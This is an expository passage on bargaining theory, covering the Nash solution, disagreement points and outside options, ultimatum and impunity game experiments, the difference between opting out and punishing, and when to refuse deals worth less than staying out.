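# Refusing to take part in bargaining: outside options, opting out and outcomes worse than no deal

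## The bargaining problem and the meaning of a negative outcome

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies people or organisations who could gain by cooperating but want different terms. Suppose Ruth and Omar can share 10 if they agree on how to divide it, and get none of it otherwise. Ruth also has an offer of 4 from someone else, which she can take only if she gives up on Omar. Omar has no other offer. When Omar proposes a division, Ruth can accept it or leave and take the 4. In some situations she can also give up something of her own to make Omar worse off. Which divisions she should refuse depends on what she compares them with, and bargaining theory has separate names for several points of comparison she might use.

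### The terms

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes each person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For modest sums, the amount of money can often serve as the utility, as it does in the example of Ruth and Omar.

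The feasible set contains every pair of utilities the two can reach by agreement. Here it consists of all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to 10 or less. Nash required the set to be convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. This is a weak requirement because two people who could settle on either of two deals could also pick one by lottery. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A division of 5 and 4 is inefficient because it leaves 1 unclaimed. Five each is efficient, and so is 10 for Omar and nothing for Ruth.

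The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the players receive while they have no agreement, or if they never reach one. An outside option is what one player can get by leaving the negotiation for good and going elsewhere. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the difference with a house sale. Aruna values her house at £50,000 and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. While they haggle, Aruna still lives in the house, and the benefit of living there is part of her payoff during disagreement. A fixed bid from another buyer is her outside option, and taking it ends her talks with Mohan.

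The surplus is the total an agreement yields beyond the sum of the players' no-deal payoffs. In the house example it is £20,000. For Ruth and Omar it is 6, if Ruth's no-deal payoff is 4 and Omar's is zero. An agreement meets the participation condition, which economists call individual rationality, if it gives each player at least what they would get by not taking part, which for Ruth is 4.

Negotiation courses call the payoff from failing to agree a party's BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a benchmark where language models negotiate business-school cases, and measures each side's surplus relative to its BATNA. One of its screening tests is a case in which no possible agreement is better for both sides than their alternatives, so a competent negotiator has to walk away.

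A player's maximin value is the highest payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the others do. Ruth's is 4 as long as nobody can interfere with her other offer. Nash made a similar assumption in his 1950 paper, that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Without that assumption, a player's maximin value can differ from what the player expects to get by leaving. If Omar could ring the other party and persuade them to lower their offer to 2, Ruth could still expect 4 from leaving if she thought he would keep quiet, but she could guarantee only 2.

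### The Nash solution

Nash looked for a rule that would pick one outcome from every bargaining problem, and he laid down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture notes, states them as four:

- The outcome is Pareto efficient.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same utility.
- A change in the units or the zero point of a player's utility scale changes the numbers in the answer but leaves the agreement as it was.
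- If the players would choose a certain deal from a large set, and some of the other deals then become unavailable, they still choose it.

Only one rule meets all four. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from the agreement, d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs, and neither player may end up below the disagreement payoff.

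Suppose Ruth gets her 4 whenever she and Omar have no agreement, so that the disagreement point is (4, 0). If her share of the 10 is x, the product is (x − 4)(10 − x). It is zero at x = 4 and x = 10 and largest halfway between them, at x = 7. Ruth therefore gets 7 and Omar gets 3, so each gains 3, half the surplus. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, give the general formula for a fixed sum of money and risk-neutral players: each player gets half the total, plus half of that player's own disagreement payoff, minus half of the other's. Raising Ruth's disagreement payoff by one unit therefore raises her share by half a unit and lowers Omar's by half a unit.

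Nash's proof starts by choosing the utility scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and gave (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). The whole feasible set therefore lies inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the only possible solution for the larger set, and by the fourth condition it is also the solution for the original set.

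The formula takes the disagreement point as given, so choosing the wrong one gives the wrong answer. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two models in which the players take turns making offers. In both, the result approaches the Nash solution, provided the modeller chooses "the proper disagreement point". If Ruth gets nothing while talks drag on, and gets the 4 only after leaving for good, the disagreement point is arguably (0, 0). The formula then gives each player 5, which is more than her other offer. Economists have often used outside options as disagreement payoffs anyway, which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, describe as naive. A player may also be able to worsen the disagreement point on purpose, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to such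 threats.

### The ultimatum game

Nash's conditions do not specify how people bargain. The ultimatum game is a very simple bargaining procedure. In the version that Osborne (2004) analyses in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing and the game ends without a counter-offer.

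The textbook prediction rests on subgame perfect equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own plan. Subgame perfection requires this at every point the game could reach, including points that the players' plans would avoid. This rules out empty threats. A responder may announce that she will refuse anything under 5, but once she is offered 1, she is choosing between 1 and 0. If she cares only about her own money, she takes the 1. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, write that an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest.

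Working backwards from the responder's decision gives the equilibrium. She accepts every offer above zero and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting zero. If she would reject zero, the proposer has no best offer, because she would also accept half of any positive offer, and that would cost the proposer less. This leaves one equilibrium, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts every offer. If the money comes in whole units, there is a second equilibrium, in which the responder rejects zero and the proposer offers one unit.

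*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) connects the game to ordinary trade. A used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. If the buyer convincingly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the owner is in the position of a responder offered $1 out of $10, and on the standard analysis should accept.

Many people refuse low offers. Osborne reports the first ultimatum game experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran with 42 economics students in Cologne in the late 1970s. Proposers demanded 65% of the money on average, and 69% when the students played again a week later. Responders rejected almost a fifth of the offers. For a responder, an offer of 1 out of 10 is a gain of 1 compared with rejection but a loss of 4 compared with an equal split.

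### Why utility has no natural zero

In the standard theory, the sign of a utility means nothing until someone defines what zero stands for, so a negative utility is not by itself a reason to refuse an outcome. As Nash points out, if u is a utility function for a person's preferences, then so is au + b, for any positive number a and any number b.

A deal that gives Ruth 7 has utility 7, her other offer has utility 4, and a coin toss between 7 and nothing has utility 3.5. She ranks them in that order. Subtracting 10 from each utility gives −3, −6 and −6.5, which leaves the order the same, so Ruth will make the same choices. The Nash solution also still gives her 7 out of the 10, though her disagreement payoff is now −6 and her utility from the agreement is −3.

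Every bargaining problem has one outcome in which the two bargainers do not cooperate, and Nash set the utility of that outcome at zero by convention. In his example, Bill and Jack barter goods. Bill starts with a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, which are worth a total of 12 to him. In the solution, he gives Jack everything except the box and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. His goods are then worth 24 to him, so he has gained 12 and his utility on Nash's scale rises from 0 to 12. If he had instead swapped his box, worth 4 to him, for Jack's hat, worth 2, his goods would still have had a positive total value of 10, but the outcome would have been −2 on Nash's scale.

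The units of utility are as arbitrary as the zero. In Nash's example, Bill gains 12 from the trade and Jack gains 5, but this does not mean that Bill did better than Jack. If all of Jack's numbers were doubled, they would describe the same preferences and lead to the same trade.

### What an outcome can be negative against

The first candidate for zero is the status quo, meaning what each person has now, such as Bill's goods. But refusing a deal does not always preserve the status quo. A tenant whose lease ends next month cannot stay on the current terms by turning down the new lease.

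A second candidate is the situation in which the two had never met. It differs from the status quo when one of them has already borne a cost because of the relationship. In Osborne's "holdup game", the responder decides, before an ultimatum game begins, how hard to work on producing the sum that the two will divide. Little effort costs her L and great effort costs more. Because she expects an offer of zero whatever she does, she makes little effort and finishes with −L. Rejecting the offer would also leave her with −L, since she has already made the effort. Her outcome is therefore zero relative to rejection, but a loss of L relative to never having met the proposer. If the proposer repaid part of her cost, she would be better off than if she had rejected the offer but still worse off than if they had never met.

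The outside option and the maximin value are two more candidates. The last candidate is whatever happens if talks fail, which depends on how they fail. Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, distinguish a deadlock point, where the parties bargain forever without a result, from a breakdown point, where one of them abandons the talks and both take their best outside options. For the married couples in one of Muthoo's examples, deadlock is a marriage without much cooperation and breakdown is divorce.

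An event that neither side controls can also end talks. Muthoo supposes that the housing market might pick up while Aruna and Mohan are still haggling. Each would then trade with somebody else, Aruna at a profit of £3,000 and Mohan at a profit of £7,000. If Aruna sold for £52,000 today, she would get £2,000 more than the house is worth to her, which is £1,000 less than her profit if the market picked up. Muthoo concludes that she would not sell at that price.

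Judging the same proposal against each of the five references can give different answers. Suppose Omar offers Ruth 3 and wants to keep 7. Ruth has already spent 1 preparing for the talks. She has another offer, and Omar could halve its value, though she does not expect him to. If the talks run to their deadline and fail, there is a one in four chance that the other offer will have lapsed. The table measures Ruth's utility relative to what she has today.

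| Reference | What it is worth to Ruth | Omar's offer of 3, measured from it |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | +3 |
| Never having met Omar (she keeps the 1 and takes the 4) | 5 | −2 |
| Outside option, taken now | 4 | −1 |
| Maximin value, before Omar proposes anything | 2 | +1 |
| Talks run to the deadline and fail | 3 | 0 |

Ruth can no longer choose never to have met Omar, but she can still leave now, so the relevant figure for her decision is −1, unless she comes to think that Omar will interfere.

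People sometimes accept deals that pay them money but are negative relative to what they would get by refusing. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one bargainer could collect roughly 80% of the available sum by not agreeing, while the other would get little or nothing. A substantial number of pairs still split the money equally, so the favoured bargainer in those pairs gave up about 30% of the total. The subjects bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, which Anbarci and Feltovich think may limit how far the result applies to anonymous bargaining.

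## Accepting, opting out and punishing as three different acts

Suppose Omar proposes to keep 8 of the 10 and give Ruth 2. In this version of the example, each has an alternative to the deal, worth 3 to Omar and 1 to Ruth. Ruth can also give up her alternative to damage Omar's position, so she has three possible replies.

| Ruth's reply | Omar's payoff | Ruth's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 8 | 2 |
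| Opting out | 3 | 1 |
| Punishing | −1 | 0 |

If Ruth cares only about her own payoff, she accepts. Opting out and punishing both reduce her payoff, and reduce Omar's by more. Opting out lowers his payoff from 8 to 3 because he loses a gain that he could make only with her help. A large loss to Omar is therefore not evidence that Ruth has punished him.

### Telling opting out from punishing

One way to tell opting out from punishing is to check whether the other side ends up worse off than if the players had never met. If Omar had never met Ruth, he would have taken his alternative and had 3. He also has 3 if she opts out, but if she punishes him he has −1, which is 4 less.

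Ruth gives something up whether she opts out or punishes, so her loss does not distinguish the two acts. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) uses the term "punishment efficiency" for the ratio of the proposer's loss to the responder's loss when the responder refuses. Compared with accepting, Omar loses 5 and Ruth loses 1 if she opts out, while Omar loses 9 and Ruth loses 2 if she punishes. The ratio is 5 for opting out and 4.5 for punishing, so opting out hurts Omar slightly more for each unit Ruth gives up.

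The test also concerns only an act's effect on the other side. Punishing usually means giving something up to lower someone's payoff, as when members of a group pay to fine a free rider. Ruth could opt out for the same reason, giving up her gain of 1 only because she wants Omar to lose 5. Her motive would then be punitive, but Omar would still be no worse off than if he had never met her.

A dislike of inequality could lead Ruth to either act. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, explain rejections with a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. A person who has less than the other player gets a utility equal to their own payoff minus α times the gap, where α measures how much they mind being behind. Ruth's utilities are then:

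- 2 − 6α if she accepts
- 1 − 2α if she opts out
- 0 if she punishes.

Ruth accepts if α is below 1/4, opts out if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and punishes if it is above 1/2. The full model also subtracts something when a person is ahead. Ruth would be ahead by 1 after punishing Omar, so punishing would be somewhat less attractive to her.

### Rejection in the ultimatum game

In the standard ultimatum game, Ruth could only accept or reject. A rejection both declines the offer and destroys the share that the proposer would have kept, so an experimenter cannot tell from a rejection which of these the responder wanted. In the Fehr and Schmidt model, Ruth rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 whenever α is above 1/3. If α is 0.4, she would have opted out had she been able to, and if it is 0.6, she would have punished Omar, but in the ultimatum game she rejects the offer in both cases. In some versions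 of the game, the players receive a fixed sum after a refusal, which makes refusing more like opting out.

By the test above, a rejection in the standard game is merely opting out if both players would have had nothing without the game. A proposer may still regard the money as already his, and experimenters' instructions can encourage or discourage this. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, quote one set of instructions in which the experimenters told subjects they had "provisionally allocated" a sum to each pair. Other researchers objected that this wording gave neither player a clear right to the money.

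In some experiments, each player first receives money, say $10, and the pair must then divide a loss of $10. If the responder rejects the proposed division, both lose their full $10. The possible final payoffs are the same as in the standard game, but a rejection now takes away money the players already have. Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies of loss-sharing and found that responders demand significantly more in this version. If responders were only trying to avoid losses, they should have demanded less, since they lose everything they were given when they reject.

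In a 2004 meta-analysis of the standard game, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of the offers. Responders rejected offers less often when there was more money to divide.

The average rejection rate is low partly because most proposers avoid very low offers. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* gives rejection rates by size of offer from a 2006 cross-cultural study by Henrich and colleagues. Among Kenyan farmers, 90% rejected an offer of 20% of the money and 48% rejected an offer of 30%. Among US students, the figures were 35% and 15%. People in rural Missouri were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to reject low offers, so rejection rates also vary within the United States.

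A proposer may make a high offer out of self-interest, because low offers are more likely to be rejected. After allowing for the chance of rejection, a farmer who offered 30% could expect to end up with about 36% of the money, one who offered 40% could expect about 58%, and one who offered half was guaranteed 50%. The most common offer among the farmers was 40%, which is what a proposer interested only in money would have chosen.

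### Removing the harm and the message

Güth and Kocher point out that a responder in an ultimatum game can veto a proposal and can also voice disagreement, because the proposer learns of the rejection. Experimenters have removed each of these abilities separately.

| | Proposer learns of the rejection | Proposer does not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejection destroys the proposer's share** | Standard ultimatum game | Covered-response ultimatum game |
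| **Proposer keeps his share** | Impunity game | Private impunity game |

Responders who want to punish or who dislike inequality have a reason to reject only in the top-row games. If Ruth turns down 2 in an impunity game, Omar still has 8, so the gap between them grows from 6 to 8. A responder who wants to protest has a reason to reject whenever the proposer will find out. Self-image could matter in all four games, because someone who does not want to be a person who takes insulting offers can refuse one even if nobody will know.

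Bolton and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Bolton and Zwick compared the ultimatum and impunity games. In each version, ten proposers and ten responders played ten rounds and never met the same partner twice. The proposer could divide $4 equally or choose an unequal split, which ranged from $2.20 and $1.80 to $3.80 and $0.20. A third group played the ultimatum game with their choices hidden from the experimenter, to test whether people made fair offers only because someone was watching.

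In the last five rounds, the proposer chose the unequal split and the responder accepted it in 30% of the ordinary ultimatum games, 46% of the anonymous ones and all of the impunity games. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects gives up money but leaves the proposer's share intact. No responder did this in those rounds, which suggests that responders in ultimatum games reject to affect what the proposer gets.

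The proposers' behaviour is harder to interpret. In this version of the impunity game, a responder could still hurt the proposer by rejecting an equal split, so offering the unequal split was also the safe choice. *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*, a replication of the experiment, found that almost nobody rejects an equal split but that proposers behave as if many responders would.

In three experiments reported in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009), 30–40% of responders who faced an unfair offer rejected it in the impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The rate was about the same in the private impunity game, where the proposer never learned what the responder had done. Rejections in the two impunity games cannot be punishment or an attempt to reduce inequality, and the private ones cannot be a message to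 the proposer, so the likely motive is self-image or anger that overrides self-interest. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that a sizeable share of ultimatum game rejections are also reactions to the insult in an unfair offer.

In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) thought both earlier designs had a weakness. Bolton and Zwick's proposers knew which game they were playing, so responders in the impunity game may have come to expect unfair offers. Yamagishi and colleagues used methods such as presenting a preset number of unfair offers, so their subjects may have doubted that a real proposer's money was at stake.

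In the new experiment, each person played 24 rounds of each game with real partners. The proposer could offer an equal split or keep 80%, and only the responder knew which game it was. Responders rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported being angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game. Electrodes on some responders' faces picked up frowning at unfair offers, but the frowning did not predict rejection.

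Proposers in this experiment learned only their total points, after the last round, so responders could not use a rejection to send a message. The impunity game was therefore effectively private, and its 6.5% rejection rate is best compared with the 30–40% that Yamagishi and colleagues found when rejection was private. Yamagishi and colleagues had suggested that Bolton and Zwick saw so few rejections because the instructions did not use the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used those words and still saw few rejections, so the wording is probably not the main reason. Their design is also more convincing than that of Yamagishi and colleagues, because the offers were real and equally common in both games. Some people do seem to turn down money when nobody else will be affected or informed, but it is unclear how many.

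The evidence on protest is mixed. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) ran the covered-response ultimatum game and found high rejection rates, which were higher still when proposers learned of the responses. They suggest that responders wanted their group to seem tough so that proposers would make better offers in future. Such a reputation is useful only if a rejection can reduce the proposer's payoff, which may be why publicity made no difference in the impunity games of Yamagishi and colleagues. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* also reports that responders rejected some unfair offers in private but significantly more in public.

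Responders also reject offers less often when a rejection might not hurt the proposer. CORE Econ describes an experiment in which some proposers faced two responders and needed only one to accept. Individual responders became less likely to reject an offer of any given size, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the money to 26%. A desire to punish would explain this, since one responder's refusal doesn't hurt the proposer if the other accepts. Fear of losing the money to a rival could also explain part of it.

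### Punishment or dislike of inequality

Punishment and inequality aversion could both explain why responders reject fewer offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game. To separate them, an experiment has to change what the proposer intended while keeping the payoffs the same. In *Does a second offer that becomes irrelevant affect fairness perceptions* (2021), Voslinsky, Lahav and Azar surveyed 203 students about a game in which the proposer makes two sealed offers. The responder picks one without looking, sees both, and can then accept or reject only the one picked. The students were more willing to accept a given offer when the discarded one was higher, even though the discarded offer could no longer affect anyone's payoff. Someone who cared only about the final division would have ignored it. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people respond to how the proposer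 meant to treat them.

Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) cite two studies in which the lowest offer a responder would accept was only weakly related to how prosocially the same person behaved in other games, such as one in which they decided how much to give a stranger. If a general concern for equality caused most rejections, the relationship should be stronger.

Some rejections do not look like punishment. In Papua New Guinea, responders often rejected offers of more than half the money. CORE Econ suggests that they disliked the inequality even though it favoured them, or did not want the social debt that comes with a large gift.

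Anger may also play a part in the ultimatum game, despite the findings of Buskens and colleagues. Güth and Kocher report that responders rejected fewer unfair offers after an enforced cooling-off period. They also report that tight time limits increased rejections, although this effect disappeared with repetition.

### Paying only to harm

The impunity game lets a responder decline without harming the proposer. *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency* (Rabin, 1997) describes a "sabotage game" in which the responder can harm the proposer but cannot decline. The proposer divides $20, either equally or with $18 for himself and $2 for the responder. The responder can then pay 10 cents to reduce the proposer's share by $3. If she does this after the unequal split, he ends up with $15 and she ends up with $1.90.

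Rabin ran no experiment, so there are no sabotage rates to compare with the rejection rates above. He conjectures that many responders would pay 10 cents for sabotage, for much the same reason that they reject unfair ultimatum offers. Self-image would be a poor explanation, because the responder keeps nearly all of the insulting $2. Inequality aversion could explain it, since paying 10 cents narrows the gap from $16 to $13.10. In the Fehr and Schmidt model, she would pay if α were above about 0.03, but would reject $2 out of $20 in an ultimatum game only if α were above 0.125. If sabotage cost her as much as it cost him, the gap would stay the same, and inequality aversion could no longer explain why she would pay.

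The test of never having met needs amending here. The responder has clearly paid to harm the proposer, even though he ends up with $15, probably much more than he would have had without her. The test applies to someone who declines a deal. When someone takes part in a deal and then damages it, the right comparison is with the same deal left undamaged.

Cheap punishment of this kind may not deter anyone. A proposer who cares only about money chooses the unequal split even if he is certain the responder will retaliate, because he still gets $15, compared with $10 from an equal split. The retaliation then wastes $3.10. In an ultimatum game with the same two offers, a proposer who expects the responder to reject the unequal one offers $10, because a rejection would leave him with nothing. Rabin argues that employers can face the same choice as the proposer in the sabotage game. A company may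 push through an unfair contract knowing it will lead to strikes, a consumer boycott or poor work, because fair wages would cost it more.

### Strikes, boycotts and passive threats

Rabin groups these responses together as retaliation, but some are closer to opting out. Suppose Omar is an employer who makes 8 if his present workers accept his terms and 3 if he hires others instead. If the workers stay home and leave him free to hire others, he makes 3, the same as if he had never met them. If they also block the gates so that nobody can work, his running costs leave him with −1, and they have punished him.

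CORE Econ asks students to model a strike as an ultimatum game. This works for a take-it-or-leave-it final offer, but rejection in the game leaves both sides with nothing, whereas an employer who can hire other workers would still have something. Strikers also usually expect to return, so the relevant payoffs are often the disagreement payoffs, which each side receives during the dispute, such as strike pay and sales from stock, rather than the outside options.

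Money that the employer has already spent complicates the test. If Omar has paid 4 for machines that only his present workers can operate, he ends up with −1 when they leave, which is worse than if he had never met them. But the workers have done nothing except leave, so the test should normally ignore costs that the other side chose to bear beforehand. It should count those costs if the workers had promised to stay so that he would buy the machines, because their promise would then have caused the loss.

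A customer may join a boycott purely to hurt the company, and may pay more elsewhere as a result. But the company loses only that customer's business, which it would not have had if they had never met. The same is true when thousands of customers each stop buying, even though the combined loss could close the company. If the organisers threaten its suppliers or intimidate other shoppers, they are punishing the company, because they take away trade it would have had without them.

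In a passive threat, someone threatens to stay idle when another person needs their help. Suppose a wall on Ruth's land is about to collapse and flood Omar's garden. Mending it would cost her 1, save him 4 and bring her no benefit. She refuses to mend it unless he pays her. She would have had no reason to mend the wall if they had never met, so staying idle leaves him no worse off than he would have been in that case. She is opting out, although her refusal may feel like a threat to Omar. Her refusal is also easy to believe, because not mending the wall saves her 1.

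Now suppose the wall protects her garden too, and mending it is worth 2 to her. If she and Omar had never met, she would mend it for her own sake and be 1 better off, and he would get his 4 for free. If she leaves it broken to make him pay, she gives up that 1 and he loses his 4. This is punishing, even though all she does is stay idle. Omar has more reason to doubt this threat, because once he has refused to pay, Ruth would do better to mend the wall.

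A promise or an earlier act can change the answer in the same way. If Ruth had agreed to mend the wall and Omar had sent another builder away, or if she had damaged the wall herself, her refusal to help would leave him with a loss she had caused, and he would have been better off never having met her.

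## When an agent should reject an outcome worse than staying out

The simplest reason to opt out of a deal is that accepting it would be worse. Suppose someone offers Ruth a deal worth −1 to her. The argument that she should reject it has four premises:

- Zero on her utility scale is what she gets by staying out.
- Staying out is really available to her, and nobody can change what she gets by doing it.
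- Accepting brings her no later benefit, and refusing brings her no later cost.
- She judges the decision at the moment of the offer, by what she knows then.

If all four hold, accepting gives Ruth −1 and staying out gives her 0, so she should stay out. The same reasoning applies to the other bargainers, so a deal they would all accept has to give each of them at least 0. This is called the participation condition. Economists who design bargaining procedures usually impose it from the start, because otherwise some of the people the procedure needs would stay out.

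Sometimes no deal gives both sides at least what they could get elsewhere. If Ruth and Omar can share 10, but Ruth can get 4 elsewhere and Omar can get 7, every division leaves at least one of them short. They should both walk away, which is also efficient, since they make 11 apart and only 10 together. Negotiation courses use "zone of possible agreement" for the set of deals that both sides prefer to walking away, and here that set is empty. Zhu and colleagues used a screening test of this kind, in which two copies of the same language model negotiated over the purchase of a site. Neither copy was given the other's alternative, so each could identify a particular offer as worse than its own alternative but could not work out that no deal would suit both.

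### Dividing a loss

Suppose Ruth and Omar have damaged a hall they hired together. The owner will settle for a total of 10 if they pay tonight. Otherwise the owner will sue, which will cost each of them 10. Omar offers to pay 3 if Ruth pays 7. Compared with what she has today, Ruth gets −7 if she accepts and −10 if she refuses, so she should accept. It would be a mistake to refuse just because −7 is below zero, since zero represents her position today, which she can no longer keep.

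Adding 10 to every payoff makes this easier to see. Refusal is then worth 0 to each of them, and Omar's proposal gives Ruth 3 and himself 7. This is an ordinary ultimatum game over 10, with an offer of 3.

Adding a constant to someone's utilities never changes their choices, but adding a constant to sums of money might, because people may feel differently about losing 7 and gaining 3. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes against a reference point. According to it, losses weigh more than equal gains, which should make responders more willing to accept a poor division of a loss. But responders might also resent unfairness more when losing, which would make them less willing.

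Cochard and Flage add both effects to the Fehr and Schmidt model. In their version, α is still the dislike of being behind, θ is the extra weight on losses and ρ is the extra dislike of inequality when there is a loss to share. For a total of 10, the smallest share that a responder will accept, measured from the outcome of rejection, is

10α / (θ/ρ + 2α).

If α is 0.4 and the two effects are equally strong, this comes to about 2.2, the same as in the standard game. Ruth accepts −7, equivalent to an offer of 3, and rejects −8. If ρ is twice θ, she demands about 3.1 and rejects −7 as well. If θ is twice ρ, she demands 1.4 and accepts −8.

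The experiments mostly point to a stronger dislike of unfairness. In *Gain and Loss Ultimatums*, Buchan, Croson and colleagues (2005) had the same people play both versions, first in the United States and then in the United States, China and Japan. Offers and demands were higher over losses. Cochard and Flage list the difference as significant in the American and Japanese samples but not in the Chinese one. But in three later experiments in China, reported in *Sharing losses and sharing gains*, Zhou and Wu (2011) found that responders generally rejected unfair offers more often over losses and rated them as more unfair.

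In *Increased neural responses to unfairness in a loss context*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2013) scanned participants' brains while they responded to 24 unfair divisions of a ¥50 gain and 24 of a ¥50 loss. Participants rejected 49% of the unfair gains and 66% of the unfair losses. These rates cover 21 of the 27 participants. The researchers excluded three who never rejected anything, two who rejected nothing in the gain version and one who rejected every unfair loss. Both rates would have been lower with all 27 included.

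Across 17 studies of loss-sharing, Cochard and Flage found an average rejection rate of 31%, compared with the 16% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found for gains. The two figures come from different samples, so comparisons within the same study are more reliable. In 16 such comparisons, responders' minimum demands averaged 0.39 standard deviations higher for losses than for gains. In the loss version, the average responder demanded about 36% of the total. A responder with that demand would refuse to pay 7 for the damaged hall and end up paying 10.

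Most participants in these experiments lost money the experimenter had just given them, which may not feel like a real loss. To avoid this problem, some researchers handed over the money weeks in advance, or had people divide waiting time or electric shocks instead. Cochard and Flage found that people demanded about the same share whether they were losing money, time or physical comfort.

The difference may not hold in every setting. *Gains versus Costs in Legislative Bargaining* describes experiments in which groups voted on how to divide gains or costs. In one series, the payoffs ensured that even voters left out of the winning coalition did reasonably well. Over the last five rounds of that series, voters included in a proposed coalition rejected proposals about equally often whether the group was dividing gains or costs.

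So people often treat the two versions differently, although someone who cares only about money should not. Refusing to pay 7 isn't always a mistake. A person who hates an unfair loss enough may prefer to lose 10, in which case the utilities in the example are wrong for that person. But someone who refuses only because −7 is negative is mistakenly comparing it with 0 instead of −10.

### When others can act on someone who refuses

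Ruth might be free to refuse a deal and still be unable to keep what she has. Suppose Omar lives upstream from her and proposes a water agreement that would cost her 1. If she refuses, he might leave the stream alone or he might divert it, which would cost her 5. She can protect herself completely by installing a tank at a cost of 2, but she has to install it before she knows whether he will divert the stream.

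| Ruth's choice after refusing | Omar leaves the stream alone | Omar diverts the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 |
| Install a tank | −2 | −2 |

Ruth's maximin value is −2, because the tank guarantees her that much and no other option guarantees her more. She should therefore reject any agreement worth less than −2, whatever she believes about Omar. At least one proposed solution for games with three or more players can give a player less than its maximin value. A player who is free to refuse has good reason to reject such an outcome.

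The agreement on offer is worth −1 to Ruth, which is above her maximin value, so her decision depends on how likely Omar is to divert the stream. If the probability is q, doing nothing is worth −5q on average, so she should refuse the agreement if q is below 1/5 and accept it if it is above 1/5. An agent that always valued refusal at its maximin value would accept too many agreements, because it would accept losses to avoid things that other people were unlikely to do. If Omar would divert the stream only to make her sign, Ruth also has to consider whether giving in would encourage more threats.

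Voting against a proposal does not always let an agent stay out of it. Suppose Ruth and two neighbours have to share a repair bill of 12 and decide the split by majority vote. If the other two vote for a split in which Ruth pays 10, she owes 10 even though she voted against it. Applying the participation condition to her means comparing that outcome with what she would get by leaving the group, if the rules let her leave. If she can't leave, her vote still matters when it could change the result, but it does not give her a veto.

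### Benefits and costs that come later

A deal that loses money today can be worth accepting for the later business it brings. Suppose Omar asks Ruth to fill a first order at a loss of 2. She will then make 1 on each monthly order for as long as the relationship lasts, and each month there is an 80% chance that it continues. Her expected later gain is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to 4, so accepting is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to her. If the chance of continuing each month were below 2/3, the expected gain from later orders would not make up for the loss.

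Ruth should count these gains only if she needs to fill the first order to get them, and then only the amount above what she would earn elsewhere in the same months. A customer who promises future business in return for a low price today has a reason to exaggerate. After she fills the first order, the 2 she lost on it is no reason to stay. If Omar then asks for another order at a loss, she has to compare that order, and whatever would follow from it, with leaving.

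If Ruth accepts a bad deal, Omar and anyone else who hears about it may expect her to accept another, while refusing may bring her better offers later. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* reports higher rejection rates in public, which fits a concern for reputation but does not show that refusing helps people later. In principle, the same concern could justify refusing an offer that is better than nothing.

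When a deal has several parts, the participation condition applies to the whole package. Zhu and colleagues describe such negotiations as a chance for each side to give way on what it cares about less. For example, a job might require Ruth to move, which she values at −3, but bring her extra salary, which she values at 5. She would lose from the move alone, but the package is worth 2 to her. If she could accept or refuse each part separately, she would take only the salary.

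### Before, during and after private information arrives

Whether a deal is worse than staying out can depend on when someone asks. Economists distinguish three times:

- **Ex ante:** before anyone has private information.
- **Interim:** after each party has learned its own private information but not the other's.
- **Ex post:** after everything has come out.

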